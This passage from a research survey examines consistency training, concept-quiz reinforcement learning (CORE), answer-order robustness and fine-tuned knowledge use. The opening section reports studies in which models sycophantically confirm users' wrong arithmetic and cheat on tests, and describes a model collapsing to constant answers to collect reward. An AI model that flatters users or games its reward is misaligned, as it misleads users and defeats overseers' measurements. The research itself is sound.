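Training can also make a stable fault worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave open models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, such as a claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Only 25% of the training runs reduced this fault, whereas 63% reduced a tendency to cheat on tests. Africa and Mani suggest that the models cheated in many different ways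 but agreed with users in much the same way each time, so consistency training reinforced the agreement. Plain self-training did not make the models more likely to confirm wrong arithmetic on average.

Li and colleagues used none of the seven methods, and the effect nearly vanished in Llama models that had already been trained as chatbots. Even so, the result is more direct evidence of the danger than the tentative link Mancoridis and Hitzig found between self-consistency and medical mistakes, because Africa and Mani changed the models' consistency and measured what happened.

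Rewarding a model too strongly for agreeing with itself can make its answers useless. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model was rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy on new mathematics tests roughly doubled at first, but could collapse with longer training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes such a collapse. A small Qwen model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer, as it did for an unrelated question about a wheel. It got full reward because all its attempts agreed. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for much more training on self-consistency, but only with other objectives or limits on how far the model can drift.

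### Training the judge on right answers

The alternative is to reward correct judgements. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems, with rewards based on the known answers. The smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 46% to 62%. Its own solutions were right 21.7% of the time, slightly more than the 20.2% for a copy trained to solve the problems directly. Better judging therefore carried over to solving, but the training depended on having the correct answers.

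Without one, the outcome depends on what the model already gets right. Consistency fine-tuning would discard GPT-4o's ABAB poem, because GPT-4o rejected its own rhyme. If GPT-4o sometimes found a real rhyme and approved it, training on those poems could remove the contradiction. But a model that defines a haiku as 5-8-5 would write such poems and approve them, so the filter would keep them all.

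## Reinforcement learning on quizzes about mathematical concepts

Trainers who know the right answers can reward a model for giving them, rather than for agreeing with itself. *CORE* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) does this for mathematical concepts that a model can state but fails to apply. The paper calls this the definition–application gap.

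The main example is the Rational Root Theorem, which concerns polynomials with whole-number coefficients. If a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. For example, 2x − 3 has the root 3/2, where 3 divides −3 and 2 divides 2. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly. But when an exercise called the root q/p instead, GPT-4o reasoned as if p were still the numerator and got the exercise wrong.

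Gao and colleagues found such cases by asking GPT-4o to describe the concepts behind exercises it had failed through conceptual errors, which it could usually do. They don't report how often it succeeded, and they started from failures, so their results give no equivalent of the potemkin rate. The rest of the study measures only whether models can apply concepts, so it doesn't show whether the smaller models they trained could define them before or after training.

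### From a textbook to 1,110 quizzes

The concepts come from *Advanced Algebra*, a Chinese textbook that covers topics from determinants and matrices to canonical forms. Gao and colleagues extracted 236 concept texts and 140 multiple-choice exercises, translated them with GPT-4o and checked the important parts by hand. They chose a Chinese book partly because its exercises are less likely to appear in English in models' training data. This precaution may be less effective for the Qwen models in the study, which were also trained on Chinese text.

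The researchers kept the 140 exercises for testing, so they needed other questions for training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model than those they trained, wrote 1,200 quizzes from the concept texts. GPT-4o then rated each quiz on six criteria, including clarity and correctness, and the researchers dropped 90 that it confidently rated "Fair" or "Poor". They don't mention any human check of the remaining 1,110, so some answer keys may be wrong.

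### The reordering test

Before training any models, Gao and colleagues used the quizzes to test whether models rely on surface cues. They made three more versions of each quiz by shuffling its answer options. A model solved a quiz "robustly" only if it got the original and all three shuffled versions right. The table gives percentages. The middle column is calculated, not measured, and assumes that a model has the same chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others.

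| Model | One answer, original order | One answer, all four orders | Expected from independent answers | Majority answer, original order | Majority answer, all four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 74.3 | 45.9 | 31 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.8 | 36.3 | 11 | 70.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 20.3 | 4 | 70.9 | 46.8 |

Getting four answers right is harder than getting one right even if the order makes no difference, so the drops may not be the strong evidence of "shallow heuristics" that Gao and colleagues take them to be. Suppose a model gets the same 39% of the quizzes right every time and has a 58% chance of getting each of the others right, whatever the order. It would score 74.4% on the original quizzes and 45.9% on the stricter test, almost exactly the same as Qwen2-Math-7B's scores.

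Lucky guesses matter too, especially for the weaker models. If Llama answered some questions reliably and picked at random among four options on the rest, a score of 44.8% would mean that it answered about 26% reliably. It would then pass the stricter test on about 27% of the quizzes. Guessing alone could therefore account for about three-quarters of its fall from 44.8% to 20.3%.

The majority answers are more informative, because voting over many attempts cancels much of the random variation. Llama's score on the original quizzes rises from 44.8% to 70.9% with voting, so its single answers must vary a lot even on the same question. Voting also shrinks Qwen's fall from 28 points to 11, which suggests that much of the fall was random. Llama still falls by 24 points, so the order probably does affect its answers.

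The quizzes themselves may have contributed. All twelve published percentages correspond to a whole number of quizzes out of 1,200, but most don't if the total is 1,110, so the test seems to have included the 90 rejected quizzes. A model could easily change its answer on a quiz that has two defensible answers.

### The missing control

To separate random variation from the effect of order, the researchers could ask each quiz four times in its original order and count how often the model gets all four right. If Qwen2-Math-7B still scored about 46%, the order would have made no difference, whereas a score of 70% would mean that shuffling caused nearly all of the fall.

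Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, ran this kind of control on 1,700 graduate-level and legal exam questions. They asked each question eight times with the options in their original order and eight times with the options mostly rearranged. Besides ordinary language models, they tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option without writing an answer, and twelve open imitations of it. The table shows how many initially correct answers went wrong at least once.

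| Model | Lost with the order unchanged | Lost with the options rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |
| Jev (two versions) | 8.8% to 9.2% | 27.0% to 27.8% |
| Open imitations of Jev | 0% to 1.3% | 23.2% to 64.2% |

Rearranging the options raised the chance of a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points across the six language models in the study. About nine-tenths of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's losses would have happened anyway, but almost none of the Jev imitations' losses would have. The six language models are newer than Qwen2-Math-7B, so their results don't show what a control on that model would have shown.

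The control can also support the original interpretation. For *DynaMath*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote ten versions of each of 501 visual mathematics problems, for instance with different numbers or graphs. Qwen2-VL-72B averaged 55.1% but got all ten versions right for only 28.3% of the problems. When a question was repeated unchanged, the model gave the same answer 98.9% of the time. Most of the drop from 55.1% to 28.3% therefore came from the changes to the problems, although some new numbers may have made a problem harder.

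The choice of orders also matters, because three random shuffles can leave the right answer in the same place more than once. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) found that such all-or-nothing scores vary noticeably with the shuffles researchers draw. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) uses a set of orders in which every option appears exactly once in every position, such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC for four options.

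Even a real order effect wouldn't show that a model misunderstands determinants, because the model might tend to pick the first option when its confidence is low. That tendency is a fault in how it chooses between options and could affect any subject.

### How the training works

Gao and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to the same quiz, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward R with the others in the group:

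A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. If one answer in four is right, its A is 1.73 and the others' is −0.58. If all four are wrong, no answer is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from that quiz.

CORE-Base, the simplest of the three training methods, uses only GRPO on the quizzes. The other two add something when all four answers are wrong.

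CORE-CR puts the concept text in front of the quiz, has the model try again, and replaces some of the failed answers with these aided ones. Each aided answer gets a bonus:

R′ = R + 0.4

The published formula also gives this bonus to wrong aided answers. Suppose two aided answers replace two of the failures. The four rewards are 1.4, 1.4, 0 and 0 if both are right, and 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0 if both are wrong. After the comparison within the group, A is 1, 1, −1 and −1 in both cases, so the wrong answers are reinforced as strongly as right ones would be. The conference abstract describes reinforcing only answers that apply the concept correctly, so the code may differ from the formula.

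CORE-KL changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The model writes an answer y* with the concept text in view. The new term then penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the text:

L_total = L_GRPO + λ · E[ Σₜ D_KL( π(· | c, q, y*₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | q, y*₍<t₎) ) ]

Here q is the quiz, c is the concept text, y*₍<t₎ is the part of the aided answer written so far, and π gives the probabilities for the next token. E is the average over aided answers. The divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q) adds up P · log(P/Q) over the possible tokens. For example, suppose the model is about to write whether a matrix is orthogonal. It gives "not" a probability of 80% with the definition in its context and 20% without it, and in each case the remaining probability goes to the same other word. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(4) + 0.2 · ln(0.25), or about 0.83. It would be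 0 if the text made no difference to the probabilities. The weight λ is 0.03 when the aided answer is right and 0.005 when it is wrong, so wrong answers still affect training, but only weakly.

Training made three passes through the quizzes, or about 26 batches of 128. None of the models received concept texts in the main tests.

### Results for Qwen2-Math-7B

The main comparison also includes a copy of the model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, presumably on the same quizzes. Each model answered every test question 21 times, and its most common answer was used as its final answer. Scores are percentages, except on CounterMath, which uses F1, which combines precision and recall.

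| Test | Untrained | Supervised | CORE-Base | CORE-CR | CORE-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises | 46.4 | 45.0 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 34.6 | 44.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 44.2 |
| CounterMath (finding counterexamples) | 13.2 | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| MMLU-STEM (science exams) | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| MATH (school competitions) | 69.1 | 59.4 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
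| Gaokao 2023 (university entrance) | 55.3 | 46.5 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 59.5 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 28.7 | 19.7 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 32.9 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 89.8 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| MAWPS (word problems) | 96.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| TabMWP (word problems with tables) | 90.2 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 90.6 |

CORE-KL's gain of 9.3 points on the textbook exercises, or 13 more right answers out of 140, is the method's best result. Other counts in the paper imply that CORE-KL solved between 15 and 26 exercises that the untrained model had failed, and failed between 2 and 13 that the untrained model had solved. The improvement is therefore probably real, though the evidence would be borderline if the true counts were 26 and 13.

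These exercises are new questions about concepts covered in training, since the quizzes drew on concept texts from the same book. People wrote the exercises, while a language model wrote the quizzes, so the gain isn't just from learning how one model writes questions. But the study didn't hold any concepts out of training, so it can't show whether, for example, a model that practised on determinants would improve on canonical forms.

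TheoremQA comes closer to testing new concepts, and Gao and colleagues highlight CORE-KL's 9.6-point gain on it. The full test has 800 questions, but all five scores are consistent with a sample of 52, which would make the gain five questions. Supervised fine-tuning matched CORE-KL on TheoremQA and beat all three methods on CounterMath. So reinforcement learning had no advantage over supervised fine-tuning on the two outside tests that depend most on concepts.

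Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on MATH, Gaokao and OlympiadBench by about nine points each, and it didn't help with the textbook. These losses resemble the third outcome that Liu and colleagues found with challenge sets. The only loss in the table for the reinforcement learning methods is CORE-CR's 0.3-point drop on MMLU-STEM.

### Concepts or more mathematics practice

CORE-Base uses no concept texts, so comparing it with the other two methods shows what the texts add. Averaged over the ten outside tests, CORE-Base gained 2.2 points, CORE-CR 2.7 and CORE-KL 2.5. The quizzes alone produced at least four-fifths of the other two methods' gains on these tests. On the textbook exercises, they produced less than half of CORE-KL's gain, with 6 additional right answers compared with 13.

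The concept texts may have had few chances to help, since the model uses them only after four wrong answers. Before training, its majority answer was already right on 87% of the quizzes, so it probably gave four wrong answers on at most about one quiz in ten.

CORE-Base also improved almost as much on competition and entrance exams (an average of 3.8 points on MATH, Gaokao and OlympiadBench) as on exercises from the textbook it had trained on (4.3 points). Learning what an orthogonal matrix is would hardly help with most olympiad problems. More likely, practice made the model better at working through mathematics questions in general, or at finishing an answer in the required form, much as training on the test task did for older base models. CORE-KL gained 9.3 points on the textbook and 3.3 on the same three tests, which is a clearer difference. Its additional correct textbook answers are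 the ones most likely to come from learning particular concepts, if any of the gains do, but it got only seven more exercises right than CORE-Base.

In ablations, which change one part of the training at a time, Gao and colleagues tried rewarding answers at random and, separately, generating six answers and training on the best four. The averages below cover the seven tests they reported for every version.

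| Training | Average of seven tests | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 28.7 |
| Random rewards | 78.4 | 29.9 |
| Best four of six answers | 78.3 | 32.1 |
| CORE-Base | 80.2 | 33.9 |
| CORE-CR | 80.5 | 34.5 |

Random rewards gave almost no improvement, so the correctness of the rewards mattered. The "best four of six" version may have done badly because the selection removed most of the useful groups, so its result is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that gets three-quarters of its answers right will often have at least four right answers among six. The best four then all have the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

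Neither ablation replaces the quizzes with other mathematics. To test whether the concepts matter, the researchers would need to run GRPO on 1,110 ordinary problems of similar difficulty and format, such as multiple-choice arithmetic or geometry. If that model improved as much on OlympiadBench but less on the textbook, the OlympiadBench gains would come from practice and the textbook gains from the concepts.

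Two further experiments suggest that the gains come from practice rather than concept use. In one, a separate copy of the model checked whether each answer used the target concept correctly, and answers that did earned an extra reward of 0.4 even if the final answer was wrong. On another set of seven tests, the model trained this way averaged 78.7, compared with 79.1 for CORE-Base without the extra reward. Rewarding concept use would probably help if it were behind the gains, although a model of this size may be a poor judge of it.

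In the other experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, wrote the quizzes instead of the 72-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues kept only the 670 quizzes that the model could already answer correctly by majority vote. Training on them with CORE-CR raised the average score on eight outside tests by 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the original quizzes. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on knowledge from a much larger model. But CORE-CR uses the concept texts only after four failures in a row, which would be rare on quizzes the model could mostly solve.

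The gains were also much smaller in other models. CORE-CR raised the average score on nine tests by 0.4 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 0.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Those tests don't include the textbook exercises, TheoremQA or CounterMath, so they provide no direct evidence about the definition–application gap in these three models. Even for Qwen2-Math-7B, switching to a closely related training algorithm (PPO) reduced CORE-CR's gain on OlympiadBench from 5.8 points to 0.6.

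### Signs that the trained models use concepts

Gao and colleagues also read the answers to 19 textbook exercises that both CORE-CR and CORE-KL solved but the untrained model or CORE-Base missed. In 10 cases, both answers used the right concept and neither relied on a shortcut, such as eliminating options without a reason. The other 9 cases were mixed, but in no case did both answers rely only on shortcuts. However, they don't report checking the untrained model's correct answers in the same way. That model may use concepts just as often when it gets an exercise right. If so, training would have made it succeed more often without changing how it solves the exercises.

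One of their examples asks which matrix must be orthogonal if A and B are. A matrix M is orthogonal if MᵀM is the identity matrix I. CORE-Base chose kA, where k is any nonzero number, even when the prompt included this definition. That is wrong unless k is 1 or −1, because (kA)ᵀ(kA) = k²I. CORE-KL rejected kA and correctly chose AB without the definition in its prompt.

CORE-KL applied the concept properly to one option but reached the right answer on the other, AB, with an unsound argument. Its explanation was that the columns of AB are perpendicular and have length 1 because they are combinations of the columns of A, which have both properties. But most combinations of such columns have neither property. The conclusion also requires B to be orthogonal, since (AB)ᵀ(AB) = Bᵀ(AᵀA)B = BᵀB = I.

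The researchers did not repeat the reordering test after training. In the closest test, they put one to three unrelated concept texts before each exercise and checked whether the model kept its right answers. CORE-CR and CORE-KL kept more than the untrained model and CORE-Base did, but both had trained with concept texts in front of quizzes, so they may have been more used to extra text. Nobody knows whether the training would have raised Qwen2-Math-7B's score of 45.9%, or whether any rise would reflect better understanding or just steadier answers.

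### Much stronger models

The models in *CORE* have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025. In 2026, far stronger models solved open mathematical problems, and computers checked some of the proofs. A correct proof has to apply every definition it relies on, so these stronger models can apply advanced concepts. The failures of Qwen2-Math-7B are therefore poor evidence about the stronger models.

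A proof doesn't show how often a model misapplies a concept, though. A system can make thousands of attempts and discard those that fail the check, whereas someone who asks a single question sees the first answer. *From Abstract to Contextual* tested 61 models on competition problems rewritten as realistic scenarios and concluded that near-expert benchmark skill hasn't fully carried over to such settings. In the study by Song and colleagues, even GPT-6.1-sol, at low reasoning effort, gave the same answer all eight times on only 82% of the unchanged questions.

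It is also unclear whether this kind of training would help such models. They would probably answer most of the 1,110 quizzes correctly, so training would almost never use the concept texts. A useful test would need concepts that the models can define but often misapply, perhaps from recent research papers. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

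## Facts learned in fine-tuning but not used in reasoning

The quizzes in *CORE* covered concepts that had probably appeared many times in Qwen2-Math-7B's training data, so it is hard to tell what the model had learned when it got an exercise wrong. Researchers have more control if they teach a model a new fact, check that it can repeat the fact, and then ask a question that requires it. Models often fail such questions, even when the reasoning is trivial for a person.

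### The reversal curse

In the best-known early example, *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", with 30 wordings of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first and the question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

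Adding other facts in both orders to the training data didn't help. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they understand that "A is B" implies "B is A". They have trouble only when they must retrieve the fact from their parameters.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues collected 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had named a celebrity's parent. When given the parent's name, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each.

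Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got models to answer reversed questions by training them on text in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of each fact. This raised a Gemma model's accuracy on the invented celebrities from near zero to 45%, but accuracy fell to 0% if the training never hid the name. The model's internal values for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably answers in both directions by storing two separate entries rather than one unified version of the fact, though they could rule out only simple, linear links between the entries.

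### Two new facts in one question

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) study questions that combine two new facts. They took the facts from a biomedical database and an academic one, and turned each into a question-answer pair for fine-tuning. In a chaining task, the model must use the answer to one question to answer the next.

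| Use | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo? | IGFBP3 |
| Training | Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3? | Mecasermin |
| Test | Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo? | Mecasermin |

In an intersection task, the model has to find what two things have in common. It learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone, along with distracting facts such as a side effect of acitretin. It must then name the protein that carries both.

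Before fine-tuning, six Qwen and Llama models answered 3.8% to 6.0% of the single-fact questions correctly, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. This suggests the facts were new to them. But the check is weak for questions like the first one in the table, because so many genes are expressed in an embryo that even an expert would rarely happen to name IGFBP3.

Dai and colleagues call the failure the knowing–using gap and measure it in two ways:

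accuracy gap = recall accuracy − accuracy on questions that use the facts

time lag = epoch when the model can use the facts − epoch when it can recall them

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two scores at the end of training. For the time lag, if the model answers the combined question correctly in ten consecutive epochs, it counts as able to use the facts from the first of those epochs.

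After fine-tuning on 1,000 facts at once, the models recalled at least 97% of them but answered only 5% to 18% of the chaining questions correctly, compared with 77% to 98% of the intersection questions. The intersection questions are much easier because the answer to either single question is also the answer to the combined one. For example, a model could ignore propiolactone, recall only that ALB carries acitretin, and still answer correctly.

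To measure the time lag, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the facts behind each question. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B could recall the facts after 10.9 epochs on average and use them after 16.9, a lag of six epochs. But the true lag could be quite different, because the first average covers all the runs that learned the facts, while the second covers only the minority that went on to use them. Training also stopped at epoch 30, so a model that first succeeded after epoch 21 could not complete the required ten epochs.

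These separate runs gave much higher chaining accuracy, from 30% to 61%, but that may not reflect better reasoning. If a model has just been trained on two answers and only one is a drug, it can get the test question right by naming that drug. This shortcut is much less useful with 1,000 facts.

Writing out the steps helps with chaining. When prompted for two reasoning steps, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the biomedical chaining questions rose from 12% to 39%. But its accuracy on intersection fell from 77% to 40%, probably in part because answers without the required label counted as wrong. The 39% may be too low for the same reason.

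Much larger models have similar trouble combining facts they already know. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning turned off. The models combined two known facts from memory in 37% to 64% of cases, but in at least 94% when the facts were in the prompt.

### How activation patching works

To find out why chaining fails, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers (36 in Qwen2.5-3B). For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer updates. When the model processes a later token, it can use the hidden states of earlier tokens, but only those from the same layer. If information about "embryo" first appears at layer 30, the model can't use it at layer 18 when processing later tokens.

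In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the basic method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one state with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish and see whether its answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

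If the answer changes to "Paris", the inserted state carried enough information about the landmark to determine the city. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the result can't be due to the language or the type of question.

Copying a state from a successful run into a failing one shows whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, but not whether the model normally depends on it. To test dependence, researchers copy the corresponding state from the failing run into the successful one and check whether the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if an answer needs two components, restoring only one will have no effect, so failing to restore the answer doesn't prove that the component is irrelevant.

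### Copying a state between layers

Dai and colleagues developed self-patching, which uses only the question the model got wrong, whereas ordinary patching needs a run that succeeds. In the embryo example, self-patching saves the states at the word "embryo", then runs the question again with the state from one layer, such as layer 27, replacing the state at another, such as layer 18. If the model now answers "Mecasermin", the patch has recovered the answer. The procedure then tries every other pair of layers.

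The table gives accuracy in percent on the biomedical facts. A question counts as recovered if any pair of layers produces the right answer.

| Model | Recall | Chaining, unaided | Chaining, best patch | Intersection, unaided | Intersection, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 | 79.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 77.4 | 95.6 |
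| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 87.4 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 81.5 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 79.5 | 92.1 |

On the academic facts, the best patch raised chaining from between 5% and 8% to between 18% and 31%.

These figures are upper bounds, because choosing the best pair requires knowing the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs, so many of the recovered answers could be due to chance. If each pair had a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing the answer by accident, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on about 48% of questions. Neighbouring pairs behave alike, so the true effect of chance is smaller, but a single pair fixed in advance would still recover fewer answers than the table suggests.

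One control addresses this fairly well. In about 500 cases where Qwen2.5-7B had learned both facts but never combined them, patching the entity recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% for patching a random token. Both figures probably come from the same search over layers, and if so, luck explains only a small part of the 64%.

A second control copied in the state from an unrelated question, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's chaining accuracy from 11.4% to 18.4%. This control is weaker because it copied only between matching layers, so it had 36 chances per question instead of 1,296. It still produced between a third and two-thirds of the gain on intersection, so much of that gain may come from disturbing the model rather than from moving the right information.

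### Stored but not routed

The patches that work best copy a state from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores a fact where the model can recall it, but not where the middle layers can reason with it. They call this knowledge–circuit misalignment. Self-patching adds no information from outside the model, so the model must already have contained what it needed to answer.

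The timing fits this account. Among runs that eventually succeeded, 73% for a Llama model and 63% for a Qwen model already had some patch that fully recovered the answer at the epoch when the model first recalled the facts. Without a patch, the models answered correctly at that point in only 12% and 5% of runs. In other runs, the patches worked but the model never succeeded without them. Dai and colleagues suggest that once a model recalls its training answers correctly, almost no error remains to drive further changes.

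Another possible explanation is that the model needs extra steps to look up the second fact. Copying a late state into a middle layer may provide them, because the state then passes through the layers in between a second time. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. The lower layers worked out the intermediate entity correctly. The upper layers then had to apply the second fact, but if the model had only met that fact on its own, they had only learned to turn a finished answer into output. The models stayed near chance on such questions however long they trained. Training and running the models with two passes through the same layers largely solved the problem.

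According to both accounts, the fact is in the wrong place for the second step. The accounts differ on whether the middle layers of a fine-tuned model are ready to use it or the model needs another pass.

### Layer-wise representation self-distillation

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). It fine-tunes the model on the single-fact questions as usual, but adds a penalty when the entity's state in a middle layer differs from its state in a late one:

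total loss = answer loss + λ · ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_middle and h_late are the states halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, each averaged over the entity's tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The late state is a fixed target, so training moves the middle state towards it. The model is not patched afterwards, and the training contains no combined questions.

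| Model | Chaining, ordinary fine-tuning | Chaining, LRSD (λ = 1) | Recall, ordinary fine-tuning | Recall, LRSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% |

Chaining accuracy nearly doubled for the Qwen models and rose by about a fifth for the Llama models. LRSD beat ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons, three for each model. The researchers chose the layers by their score on Qwen2.5-3B's test questions, which could have inflated that model's result, but the two runs they didn't use to choose the layers still averaged about 18%.

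Even the best model gets more than four-fifths of the chaining questions wrong, although the penalty did align the layers. On these questions, it reduced the relative distance between the two states from 0.34–0.71 to about 0.001. If a mismatch between these layers were the main obstacle, removing it might have produced a much larger gain. However, the model could also have made the states match by losing some of the useful information in the late one.

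A pilot run on Qwen2.5-3B complicates the explanation further. LRSD is meant to bring information from late layers into earlier ones, but pulling in either direction helped about equally. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised chaining accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%.

### A word to say or an entity to read

Shi (2026) gives a different account in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. On this view, fine-tuning teaches a model to say "Latvia" when asked for a skater's new country, but working out that country's official language requires the same internal state the model has when it reads about Latvia. After ordinary fine-tuning on the skater's new country, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia" when asked for the official language of the skater's country.

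Shi proposes LEGIBLE, a method that trains the model's state at a phrase such as "the skater's country of citizenship" to match the original model's state when it reads "This is about Latvia". The test uses questions that combine one changed fact with one the model already knew. The last column gives the share of unrelated facts that the three models still got right.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Unrelated facts kept |
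|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same questions with the original facts) | 54% | 51% | 52% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 65% to 83% |
| LRSD | 23% | 11% | 25% | 7% to 55% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 79% to 92% |

LRSD did worse than ordinary fine-tuning here and badly damaged the models' other knowledge. Dai and colleagues had checked for such damage only with the facts they taught. The comparison isn't entirely fair to LRSD, since Shi used settings chosen for 1,000 biomedical facts but trained a separate correction for each changed fact. Still, it shows that LRSD's gains don't automatically carry over to other kinds of fact.

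LEGIBLE's scores are partly due to lenient marking, which counts a question as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in the output for either of two prompts. Under stricter marking, LEGIBLE scored 45% to 53%, while ordinary fine-tuning fell to between 11% and 21%. The training phrases also resemble part of the test questions. But LEGIBLE did about as well on the three-quarters of questions that contained none of those phrases word for word, so it had learned more than the wording.

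Patching supports part of each account. When Shi patched the state from reading the new entity into the ordinarily fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on one form of the questions roughly doubled, to about 54%. The second step therefore works much better with the right state. The dispute is about what that state should be and whether the model's own late layers can supply it.

### Learning to retrieve a fact

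Another, simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that Dai and colleagues measured recall with the same questions they used in training. A model can answer those questions without being able to retrieve the fact from any other wording, let alone combine it with another fact.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared two copies of the small model Pythia-410M. One had been trained on a set of capitals written only as statements, and the other on the same capitals written in five forms, such as questions and short entries. They then fine-tuned both copies on a different set of invented capitals, written as plain statements. Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. Given the unfamiliar form "- Capital of X:", the first copy was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

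Training the first copy four times as long on the new capitals didn't help. Earlier practice with other forms helped even when every capital in it was wrong, raising accuracy on the unfamiliar form to 64%. Practice with wrong capitals could teach the model only how to retrieve capitals. It resembles the format practice that gave newer base models their lead on exam benchmarks.

Newer models are less brittle. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60% right without the extra practice, so unfamiliar wording probably explains only part of the chaining failure. A useful control would be to test each fact separately in new words, then test chaining only on the facts the model could still retrieve.

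Patching also gave a different result here than in the chaining experiment, where the entity was the best place to patch. Replacing the state just before the answer raised the first copy's accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%, but replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. The point at which a model fails to use a learned fact may therefore vary from case to case.

### Which knowledge supports new learning

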